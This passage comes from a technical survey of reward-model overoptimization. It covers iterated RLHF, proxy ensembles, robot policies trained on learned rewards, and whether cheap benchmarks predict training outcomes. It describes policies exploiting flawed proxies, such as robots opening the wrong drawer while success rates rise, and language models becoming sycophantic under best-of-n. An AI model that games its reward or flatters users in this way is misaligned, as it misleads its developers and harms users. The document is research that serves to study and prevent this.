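The requirement is so large because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose the possible outcomes fall into a million groups, and the agent will discover that it can reach only one of them. Within nearly every group, the proxy has to score a safe outcome highest, because any group might be the one the agent can reach and information about one group doesn't help with the others.

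This last assumption is open to the same objection as before, since real preferences do generalize. Marklund and colleagues therefore consider clusters of outcomes with equal value, where learning about one outcome reveals the value of its whole cluster. The requirement then depends on the probability of reaching a cluster. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances, so clustering hardly reduces the requirement. But some clusters may be much easier to reach than any single outcome in them. An agent that manages an electricity grid can't guarantee a specific sequence of events, but it may almost always be able to keep the power on. If a broad cluster like this is nearly always attainable, a is close to 1 and the theorem requires only a few bits. The theorem is a serious warning about agents in complex environments, but it doesn't establish how many comparisons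 a real proxy needs.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy, at some level of pressure, leads the agent to do better than the best uninformed policy. This requires only that some of the equally promising uninformed policies turn out better than others. The result doesn't guarantee that a particular proxy will help or identify where the gold score will peak, so a developer still has to measure the curve.

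| Assumption | *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | Marklund and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy chooses | An answer to a prompt | A course of action that leads to an outcome |
| Values of different options | Independent and normally distributed | Independent and bounded, with no particular distribution |
| Typical value of an option the data don't cover | Same as the starting policy's average | Far below that of an uninformed policy |
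| Limit on optimization | KL budget | None in the main theorem |
| Consequence of too little data | A smaller gain | Catastrophe |

The two theories differ mainly on how bad an uncovered option is likely to be. For best-of-n with ordinary text, the milder assumption seems reasonable, because every candidate comes from the starting policy. An agent trained for a long time can reach situations the starting policy would never have produced, where the pessimistic assumption is harder to dismiss. A developer shouldn't use the rule about ln M as a safety guarantee for such an agent.

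### Replacing the proxy during training

Both theories assume the designer collects all the data before optimization begins. A developer can instead periodically replace the proxy with one trained on comparisons of the current policy's outputs. If the gain of βd ln k that the 2022 formula predicts for k rounds were real, the peak would be k times as high and at k times the distance d from the starting policy. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, four rounds would raise the peak from 0.82 to 3.3 and move it from 7.4 to 118 nats. This amounts to assuming that each new proxy provides as much improvement as the first.

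Experiments don't support that assumption. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model labeled the answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy on the labels. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but for most methods gold scores had largely stopped improving after three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

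The gain was still substantial. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats, falling below its starting value. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences if each round restarted from the original policy. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

Part of this advantage came from having more data, since the fourth proxy could learn from four times as many comparisons as the first. But Wolf and colleagues also prevented the collapse using only the latest comparisons, which kept the amount of data constant, so the source of the comparisons evidently matters as well as their number. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly argues that even unlimited comparisons on the original policy's outputs may not lead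 to the best policy. Its proposed method improves the proxy's accuracy on the current policy's outputs without new labels.

A policy that has already overoptimized one proxy is hard to correct by training it on a new one. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarting is safer, but it discards anything useful the policy had learned.

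Retraining can even make the proxy worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy determines which outputs the next proxy learns from. If the policy concentrates on outputs that the proxy overrates, retraining on them can reinforce the error. In their small-scale experiments, this was most likely when the proxy was too simple to represent the true objective. They propose adding a term to the objective that accounts for the policy's influence on the next proxy, and report that this prevented the problem in a 1-billion-parameter language model.

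Retraining may also take several rounds to have any visible effect. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. Retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth round, and by then answer quality was improving less. A developer who tested just two rounds would have concluded that new comparisons didn't help.

### Combining several proxies

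Developers can also train several proxies on the same comparisons and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three ways to combine five proxies that differed only in their random seeds: taking the average score, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the proxies disagreed. With the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, the gold score showed no decline under best-of-n up to n = 12,500 (8.4 nats), so any gold peak lay beyond the range tested. The plain average still led to overoptimization when a quarter of the labels were wrong, because one proxy's large overestimate can raise the average even if the other four are accurate.

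With PPO, using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated the decline without a noticeable loss of performance. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially reduced the gain.

Five proxies provide less protection than five independent opinions would. If the average correlation between the errors of J proxies is ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

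J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent proxies. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* estimated that four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.8. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because the researchers measured errors against another reward model, and any noise in that reference looks like an error that all four share.

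Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that optimizing the average of many proxies approaches the result of optimizing the gold measure, with the shortfall halving each time the number of proxies quadruples. This holds only if the proxies' errors cancel out on average, and real errors often don't. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that proxies with different pretraining seeds made a better ensemble than proxies that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. But policies optimized against the ensemble still exploited errors that every proxy shared, and taking the lowest of the proxies' scores can't correct those errors.

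## Failures that grow while the average gold score rises

An average gold score can rise steadily while one kind of failure becomes more common, if enough other outputs improve. In the robot experiments by Luo and colleagues, training made a policy more likely to open the right drawer and also more likely to open the wrong one.

### The wrong drawer

The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if it did not succeed and the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2 percent of 512 simulated attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1 percent. In most of the remaining attempts, the robot made little progress with any drawer.

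The main proxy was Robometer, a published reward model that estimates from eight camera frames whether the robot has done what it was told. The researchers trained five policies against Robometer and five against the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They also trained three policies against another reward model, RoboReward-8B, and three with the training recipe that Robometer's developers recommend. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

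| Training signal | Success | Wrong-object failure | Any attempt that opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's recommended recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The policies all started from the same point and used the same optimizer, so the learned rewards must have caused the extra wrong-object failures. Anyone who tracked only the success rate would have thought training was going well.

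Most of the new failures replaced attempts that had achieved little, rather than successes. The researchers compared each attempt on a second drawer layout before and after Robometer training. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had achieved little became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm, with 120 trials for each type of policy. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials, the policies trained with Robometer in 24.2 percent, and those trained with true completion in 10.0 percent. Success rose from 10.8 percent to 17.5 percent with Robometer and to 20.0 percent with true completion. The 95 percent interval for the difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two trained groups is wide, from about 4 to 25 percentage points, but each of the three Robometer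 policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three completion policies.

### Why the usual checks passed

Before training against a reward model, developers usually check that it separates successes from failures. Robometer did this well on the starting policy's attempts, with an AUROC (the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure) of 0.850. But against wrong-object failures alone, its AUROC was 0.539, barely better than chance.

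The overall figure is a weighted average. A randomly chosen failure is a wrong-object failure with probability w and some other failure with probability 1 − w, so

AUROC = w · AUROC(wrong-object) + (1 − w) · AUROC(other).

Of the starting policy's 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures, so w = 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 against these and 0.914 against the other failures, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.17 · 0.539 + 0.83 · 0.914 = 0.850. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

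On the second drawer layout, Robometer did usually rank wrong-object failures above successes. Across all attempts, including those of trained policies, its AUROC was 0.372 for separating successes from wrong-object failures and 0.813 for separating successes from all failures. In 13 of the 16 attempts it scored highest, the robot had opened the wrong drawer.

To find the cause, the researchers gave Robometer the same frames with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all scores fell to almost zero. When it was to open the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Robometer evidently recognized the type of task but not which drawer the instruction specified.

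*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes how large groups of cases can dominate an aggregate AUROC and hide poor performance on a smaller, more serious group. Performance differed by up to 20 percent on clinically important subsets. Optimization can make this problem worse by turning a small group of failures into a large one.

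### Which outcomes become more common

Exponential tilting, which multiplies each output's probability by exp(λr), gives a simple rule for which outcomes will grow. Let p₀(c) be the starting probability of outcome c, and let M_c be the average of exp(λr) over the outputs with that outcome. After tilting, the outcome's probability is

p_λ(c) = p₀(c) · M_c / M,

where M is the average of exp(λr) over all outputs. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to λ gives, at λ = 0,

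d ln p_λ(c) / dλ = (mean proxy score of outcome c) − (mean proxy score of all outputs).

Under weak optimization, an outcome therefore becomes more common exactly when its mean proxy score is above the overall mean. A failure can meet this condition without scoring higher than a success.

Suppose a policy succeeds 20 percent of the time, acts on the wrong object 15 percent of the time and achieves nothing 65 percent of the time. The proxy score is 0.65 for every success, 0.60 for every wrong-object failure and 0.20 for every other failure. The mean proxy score is 0.2 · 0.65 + 0.15 · 0.60 + 0.65 · 0.20 = 0.35. Successes and wrong-object failures both score above this mean, so both should become more common as the policy is optimized against the proxy.

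| λ | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| 1 | 26% | 19% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 26% | 34% |
| 7 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| 10 | 67% | 31% | 2% |
| 30 | 86% | 14% | 0% |

This proxy scores every success above every failure, so its AUROC is 1.0, yet wrong-object failures more than double. These failures peak at a KL divergence of only about 0.75 nats, which best-of-n reaches with four or five outputs per prompt.

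The same formula holds at higher pressure if you compute both means over the tilted policy's outputs. As low-scoring outputs disappear, the overall mean rises, and an outcome that grew at first can start to shrink. In the example, wrong-object failures decline once the overall mean passes 0.60.

If the proxy instead scores wrong-object failures at 0.65 and successes at 0.60, success rises to 44 percent at about λ = 8 and then falls to 23 percent at λ = 30, the usual pattern of overoptimization. Luo and colleagues saw success fall this way in more restricted training, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns. In one GRPO run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4. In a second run, these failures rose from 14 to 53 while successes fell from 10 to 4.

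### Forecasts made before training

In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy usually took the place of stacking the target. The researchers therefore compared the mean score of the decoy stacks with that of the target stacks, rather than with the mean score of all attempts.

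Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot had used. With a decoy of nearly the same red as the target, the rule therefore predicted that decoy stacks would increase only if the decoy was in the second position. In training, decoy stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent with the decoy in the second position and fell from 18 percent to zero with it in the first.

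The third test kept the target in the first position but mixed in episodes with a blue decoy, which Robometer distinguished from the target much better. The policy applied the same position preference whichever decoy was present, and Robometer favored the target's position on average across the two decoys. The researchers therefore predicted no amplification, and decoy stacks disappeared with both colors.

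The table lists all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues applied the rule. For the drawer, the comparison group is all attempts, and for the cubes it is target stacks.

| Task and reward | Mean score of wrong-object failures | Mean score of comparison group | Forecast | Wrong-object failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Growth | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Growth | 14% → 26% |
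| Drawer, recommended recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Growth | 14% → 25% |
| Second drawer layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Growth | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No growth | 14% → 16% |
| Cubes, decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Growth | 20% → 69% |
| Cubes, decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No growth | 18% → 0% |
| Cubes, red and blue decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No growth | 18% → 0% |
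| Cubes, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No growth | 20% → 0% |

Training on the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than training on the true outcome in the five studies where the rule forecast growth, and no more in the other four. The researchers made every forecast before training except those for the two drawer studies with the unmodified Robometer reward. Each forecast needed 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, compared with 5,040 for a training run.

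Nine out of nine is impressive, but all nine studies come from two tasks and one research group. The forecast also depends on the choice of comparison group. With the decoy in the first position, decoy stacks had a mean score of 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all attempts. A developer who compared these two means would have wrongly forecast growth. To choose the right group, someone has to look at how the starting policy behaves and work out what it is likely to give up and what it is likely to do instead.

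The rule also predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For the main drawer study, the researchers reweighted the starting attempts until the mean score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Across eight training runs, success rose by an average of 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2. For a classifier trained to recognize success on the second layout, the predicted gain in success was 33 points, but the actual gain was 16.

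### Repairing the reward

Weaker optimization would only have slowed the growth in wrong-object failures, so the researchers changed the reward. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the camera frames again and gave the new frames to Robometer. An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer now looked as though nothing had moved.

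The repaired reward needed no outcome labels. On the drawer task, it raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. Decoy stacks disappeared, and success at stacking rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the physical robot, policies trained with this reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials. Re-rendering the frames without resetting the objects didn't help, so the reset must have been responsible for the improvement.

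The researchers also tried a simpler repair, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimeter. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer that far, so the rule would have given them no reward. Training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

Re-rendering works only where a developer can reset part of the world and score the result. A rough equivalent for a language model might be to remove flattery from an answer and score it again, but the editing could easily change the substance too.

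### Sycophancy and other language-model behavior

Shapira and colleagues had already derived the same condition for sycophancy. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief with probability p, and the mean reward is r₁ for agreeing replies and r₀ for correcting ones. The overall mean is p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀, so the rule becomes

dp/dλ = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) at λ = 0.

Sycophancy grows if agreeing replies have a higher mean reward than other replies. For the same reward gap, it grows fastest when the probability p of an agreeing reply is 0.5, where the initial growth is about 25 times as fast as at p = 0.01.

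The researchers took factual questions in which a user suggested an answer or challenged the model's own. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-n to a different model. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Averaging over all the prompts could have hidden the increase.

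Agreement may not fully explain the measured gaps. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of replies, and they acknowledge that reward models might have scored the agreeing replies higher because of their more encouraging tone.

Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of every agreeing reply to a prompt with a false belief. If m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(λr) over agreeing and correcting replies, and m₁ is larger, the penalty is ln(m₁/m₀)/λ. In the ideal case, this keeps the agreement rate at its starting value while changing the rest of the trained policy as little as possible. But the correction requires a classifier that detects agreement, which becomes another proxy that the policy can exploit. They didn't test the correction in training.

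In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the rule with full reinforcement learning. They edited a reward model to give more or less reward for features such as headers and lists, then predicted how each edit would change a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The predicted change in a feature was proportional to the feature's covariance with the change in reward across answers to the same prompt. They fixed the forecasts before any training. Of 24 forecasts for six edited reward models, 20 had the same sign for every starting policy, and all 20 were right after 200 steps. The researchers left two more edited models out of this analysis because answers grew so long that 30 and 48 percent hit the length limit.

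The forecasts of quality became unreliable sooner. The same method ranked the edits almost perfectly by how much they changed the gap between proxy and gold scores over steps 20 to 30, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by steps 160 to 200 the correlation had fallen to −0.77. A developer can extend the forecast by sampling from a partly trained policy and repeating the calculation.

### What the rule cannot foresee

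The rule requires labeled examples of each failure from the starting policy. A rare failure may not appear in a sample of a few hundred attempts, so the developer would have no mean score to compare.

The same limit applies to behavior developers want. The AI company Reflection wanted its Beam model to decline questions it couldn't answer. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model rarely did so at first, and the company had to add examples before reinforcement learning could strengthen this behavior.

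One partial remedy is to instruct a model to produce the missing failure and score the results with the proxy, as Shapira and colleagues did with agreeing replies. A high score would show that the proxy rewards the failure, but not whether the policy will learn to produce it.

A behavior can also spread from tasks where it is useful to tasks where it isn't. Reflection trained Beam on some tasks that required it to ask users for missing information, and then noticed it asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. Samples from those tasks alone would not have revealed this.

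### Counting each failure separately

The gold measure should therefore include a separate rate for every serious failure, alongside the average. Combining them into one score means deciding how bad each failure is, and that decision can determine whether the policy seems to have improved. In the main drawer study, suppose a success scores 1, a wrong-object failure scores −k and any other failure scores 0. Robometer training then changed the average score per attempt by 0.102 − 0.109k, which is negative if k is more than about 0.94. The right value of k depends on the task, since opening the wrong drawer may be a minor nuisance but giving a patient the wrong medicine is much worse than giving none.

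The definition of a failure can also leave out part of the problem. A robot that opened both drawers counted as successful, so the wrong-object rate excluded those attempts. With Robometer, the share of all attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 15.7 percentage points, while the rate of wrong-object failures rose by only 10.9. If a side effect matters, the developer should count it whether or not the task succeeded.

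Counting each kind of failure separately doesn't always require many more gold checks. About 100 attempts at each level of pressure are enough to show that a rise in a failure's rate from 14 to 25 percent is unlikely to be chance. But if a developer tests 20 kinds of failure at the usual 5 percent significance level, on average one will appear to change by chance even if none has. It makes sense to list the most serious failures before the test and repeat the measurement on fresh outputs when one seems to become more common.

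## How well cheap tests predict the result of full training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers takes about 8 minutes. Training a policy on a reward model with PPO took two days on 16 GPUs in each of the paper's experiments, nearly 6,000 times as much GPU time. Best-of-n curves and short training runs usually fall between the two. A developer could save full training for the proxies that did well on faster tests, but that only works if the faster tests rank proxies in roughly the same order as full training does.

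### Accuracy and the quality of the optimized policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a different share of the pairs for each. Each reward model took a turn as the gold measure while the other nine acted as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The researchers optimized an 8-billion-parameter policy against every reward model, using best-of-n and PPO, and calculated

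(gold gain from optimizing the proxy) / (gold gain from optimizing the gold measure itself).

A ratio of 1 means that using the proxy caused no loss. The proxies' accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, had a rank correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.) Accuracy is informative, but proxies with similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality. The ratio was probably also easier to predict from accuracy here than it would be for reward models from different developers, because the ten reward models differed only in their random label errors, while models from different developers also have different systematic errors.

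In one simple case, accuracy would tell a developer everything. With normally distributed gold scores and independent normal noise, the case described earlier, a fixed fraction s of any gain in proxy score is real improvement. For two random answers, the difference in gold score and the difference in proxy score have a correlation of √s, and two normal variables with that correlation have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(√s)/π. This probability is the proxy's accuracy, so

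s = cos²(π · (1 − accuracy)).

At 60 percent accuracy, about 10 percent of the gain is real. That share rises to half at 75 percent accuracy and to about 90 percent at 90 percent accuracy.

Wen, Lou and colleagues computed this relationship numerically, and some of their best-of-n results fell well away from the curve. When one of the reward models was the gold measure, gold scores hardly declined under any proxy. When another was the gold measure, they declined noticeably under nearly every proxy, although some of these proxies were about as accurate as those in the first case. Independent normal errors can't cause a decline, so the proxies must also have had other kinds of error, and accuracy doesn't measure whether errors are harmful.

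There is also a theoretical reason not to rely on low error. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), which Wen, Lou and colleagues cite, Fluri, Lang and colleagues conclude that a reward function with low training error can still lead to a policy with high regret. *Regret* is the gap between the policy's gold score and the best score possible within the same KL budget, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible scores. The earlier monitor is wrong about only one output in a thousand, but it gives that harmful output its top score. A policy that always produced such outputs would have the highest possible proxy score and a regret of 1. Reaching that policy takes a KL divergence of only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is well within the range of ordinary reinforcement learning.

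Accuracy seems more useful for comparing versions of the same proxy. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, whether the low loss came from more parameters or more data. They found weak evidence for this at n = 1,000. All their proxies shared an architecture and were trained on labels from the same gold model, so their errors may have been similar in kind and differed mainly in size.

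How well accuracy predicts the result also depends on which answers the test compares. In experiments by Wen, Lou and colleagues, accuracy predicted best-of-n results best when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, and PPO results best when it compared excellent answers with middling ones. They suggest that PPO optimizes harder, so the policy ends up writing answers that the gold measure ranks near the top, and it matters more that the proxy ranks those correctly. Taking the test answers from the policy didn't reliably help. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation with PPO results only from 0.64 to 0.67.

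### The degree of overoptimization

A best-of-n curve contains more information than an accuracy figure, but it is hard to compare many curves by eye. Kim and colleagues reduce each one to a single number, the *degree of overoptimization*, or γ. They fit the best-of-n formula d(α − βd) once to the gold scores, which gives a curve f, and once to the proxy scores, which gives a curve g. Then

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx,

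where x is the distance d and k is the largest distance tested. In words, γ is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve. If the curves coincide, γ is zero.

For example, let the gold curve be f(x) = x(0.6 − 0.12x) and the proxy curve g(x) = x(0.7 − 0.03x). With n up to 1,024, the KL divergence reaches 5.93 nats, so k = 2.44. The area under the gold curve is

0.3k² − 0.04k³ = 1.20,

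and the area between the curves is

0.05k² + 0.03k³ = 0.73.

Dividing the second by the first gives γ = 0.61.

The name is a little misleading, because γ measures how far the proxy score differs from the gold score, not whether the gold score falls. In this example the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, just beyond the range tested, so it rises throughout that range and there is no overoptimization in the strict sense. γ also depends on the scale of the proxy. If the proxy curve is exactly twice the gold curve, γ is 1, even if the proxy ranks every output perfectly. A developer who reports γ should therefore show the curves as well.

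With correct answers as the gold measure, the 14 reward models that Kim and colleagues tested on mathematics had values of γ from 0.42 to 0.99 for a policy specialized in mathematics, and from 0.35 to 1.02 for a general-purpose one. The researchers then trained policies with PPO, although they could afford to do so with only ten of the reward models for the first policy and nine for the second. Reward models with a lower γ produced better policies, with an r² above 0.7. (r² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.)

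This is encouraging because γ comes entirely from sampling an unchanged model. But γ may not predict the PPO results much better than a simpler measurement, the share of correct answers under best-of-64. From the published scores, I calculate that the r² between γ and the PPO results is 0.75 for the specialized policy and 0.81 for the general one. For the simpler measurement, it is 0.72 for both. With so few reward models, that difference could easily be chance.

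The PPO results were also close together. Depending on the reward model, the trained policies solved between 25 and 30 percent of the problems, whereas best-of-64 solved between 26 and 56 percent. On a test of 500 problems, a score near 28 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, so repeating the experiment might change the PPO ranking of many of these reward models.

### Which benchmarks predict γ

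Computing γ took over 500,000 model calls per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a fixed benchmark that would predict it. Each of their 16 designs tested whether the reward model scored correct solutions higher than incorrect solutions to the same problems. The table shows six of the designs, with correctness as the gold measure for γ.

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | When the reward model gets credit | r² with γ, specialized policy | r² with γ, general policy |
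|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without RLHF | Correct one scores higher | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a GPT-4 without RLHF | Correct one scores higher | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | Correct one scores higher | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from various models | Correct one beats all nine | 0.94 | 0.80 |
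| Three, from various models | Three, from various models | Every correct one beats every incorrect one | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Three, from various models | Three, from various models | Partial credit for each of the nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |

RewardBench uses the design in the top row for mathematics, and it predicted almost nothing. People wrote the correct solutions and skipped steps they did in their heads, so these solutions averaged 219 tokens. The incorrect solutions were much longer, so a reward model could do well by preferring short answers. One reward model picked the correct solution 95 percent of the time in this design, but only 20 percent of the time after GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions step by step. For the specialized policy, this reward model had the worst γ of all 14.

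The best designs used correct and incorrect solutions that were similar in style, took them from many models, and compared several solutions at once. Rewriting one model's answer in three styles was a poor substitute for using three models.

However, the benchmark designs that predicted γ best weren't the best at predicting PPO results. One with an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ had an r² of 0.74 for PPO, while another design's r² for PPO exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues think this is because best-of-n and PPO use the proxy differently. Best-of-n keeps only the top-scoring output, so a single overrated wrong answer can spoil the result, and a benchmark that gives credit only for a perfect ranking detects such errors. PPO learns from the scores of all the outputs in a batch, so a benchmark that gives partial credit may describe the training signal better. They warn against designing a benchmark solely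 to match γ, because that would turn γ into a target.

The explanation makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. With ten reward models, the 95 percent interval around an r² of 0.74 runs from about 0.25 to 0.93, so the two designs may be equally good.

The results for safety were weaker. Kim and colleagues used nine reward models to choose among 16 replies to each of 200 prompts, half of which were harmful, and checked whether the policy refused when it should. The r² between their benchmark and these results was not significant. The rank correlation was above 0.6, but with only nine reward models, a correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance. An existing benchmark, RM-Bench, had a strong negative correlation with the results. Kim and colleagues did no PPO training on safety prompts, so the study doesn't show whether γ predicts the result of training a policy to be safe.

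### When best-of-n and training disagree

Malik and colleagues tested far more reward models, 113 in all. They scored each one on a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three incorrect ones. The prompts cover several areas, including factual accuracy, instruction following, mathematics and safety. They then used each model to select the best of 16 answers on seven other tests. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.87, so a benchmark that takes minutes to run is a good guide to how well a reward model will do at best-of-n selection.

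The results of PPO training were harder to predict. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 policy with 17 of the reward models. Before training, it averaged 54.1 across nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
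| Same lineage, but different training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Deliberately trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

PPO results saturated for the nine reward models in the top row. Their benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, but the trained policies differed by just over one point. The three reward models from a different lineage had the highest scores on the benchmark and under best-of-16, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap.

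Even these three were fairly closely related to the policy. The researchers built them on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 but had different later training. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to outputs of the model they were built on, but it isn't clear how that would make training so much less effective.

Using the published scores, I calculate a correlation of 0.85 between best-of-16 and PPO results across all 17 reward models, but −0.54 without the three that learned from reversed preferences. Best-of-16 was very good at identifying terrible reward models, but it tended to rank the others in the opposite order to PPO. The correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models may also be partly due to the wide range of quality among them. Choosing between several decent proxies is therefore harder than the correlations of 0.85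 and 0.87 suggest.

The PPO scores also come from the best checkpoint of each reward model's runs, so they measure peak performance and would not show a later decline. A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps without a gold measure might do worse.

Cheap tests can disagree with full training even when the reward model and policy share a lineage. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared several ways of training a 3-billion-parameter reward model as a proxy, then optimized a 1-billion-parameter policy from the same Llama 3.2 family. The gold measure was a 13-billion-parameter reward model. Three of the proxies performed about equally well under best-of-n, but during PPO the gold scores for two of them quickly fell.

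The spread of a reward model's scores may explain some of these differences. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but PPO on raw scores also depends on their size. If one reward model's scores are a tenth as spread out as another's, the policy gains a tenth as much reward for the same change, while the KL penalty stays the same. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that an accurate reward model whose scores vary little across the policy's outputs doesn't necessarily give better training results. Developers can measure this spread on the pool of outputs they have already sampled.

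### Short training runs

Training for a few dozen steps avoids the differences between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but the early results can reverse as training continues. Wang and colleagues, whose forecasts of gold-score changes failed late in training, also checked whether a short run would have predicted the results better. They ranked six edited reward models by how much each widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. The rankings at steps 25 and 200 had a correlation of −0.77. A developer who stopped after 30 steps would have chosen the wrong edits.

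Almost all of the late change came from the gold score. The researchers recorded the original proxy's score in every run, and it moved by at most 0.02 standard deviations, so anyone watching only that score would have missed the change. The reversal also occurred when the researchers gave all the reward models the same spread, and when they used GRPO instead of their original algorithm.

The reversal did not occur with ordinary upgrades. When Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy with three reward models trained on more data or built on a different model, the order after 30 steps still held at step 200. The edits that reduced the reward for headers and bold text moved the policy furthest from its starting point, and none of the upgrades reduced that reward. Short runs might therefore be least reliable after a developer penalizes some common behavior, a natural step when trying to make a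 model safer. But in a follow-up test, the policy again moved further after a reduction than after an equal increase. This time the gold score didn't fall with distance, so the cause of the reversal is still uncertain.

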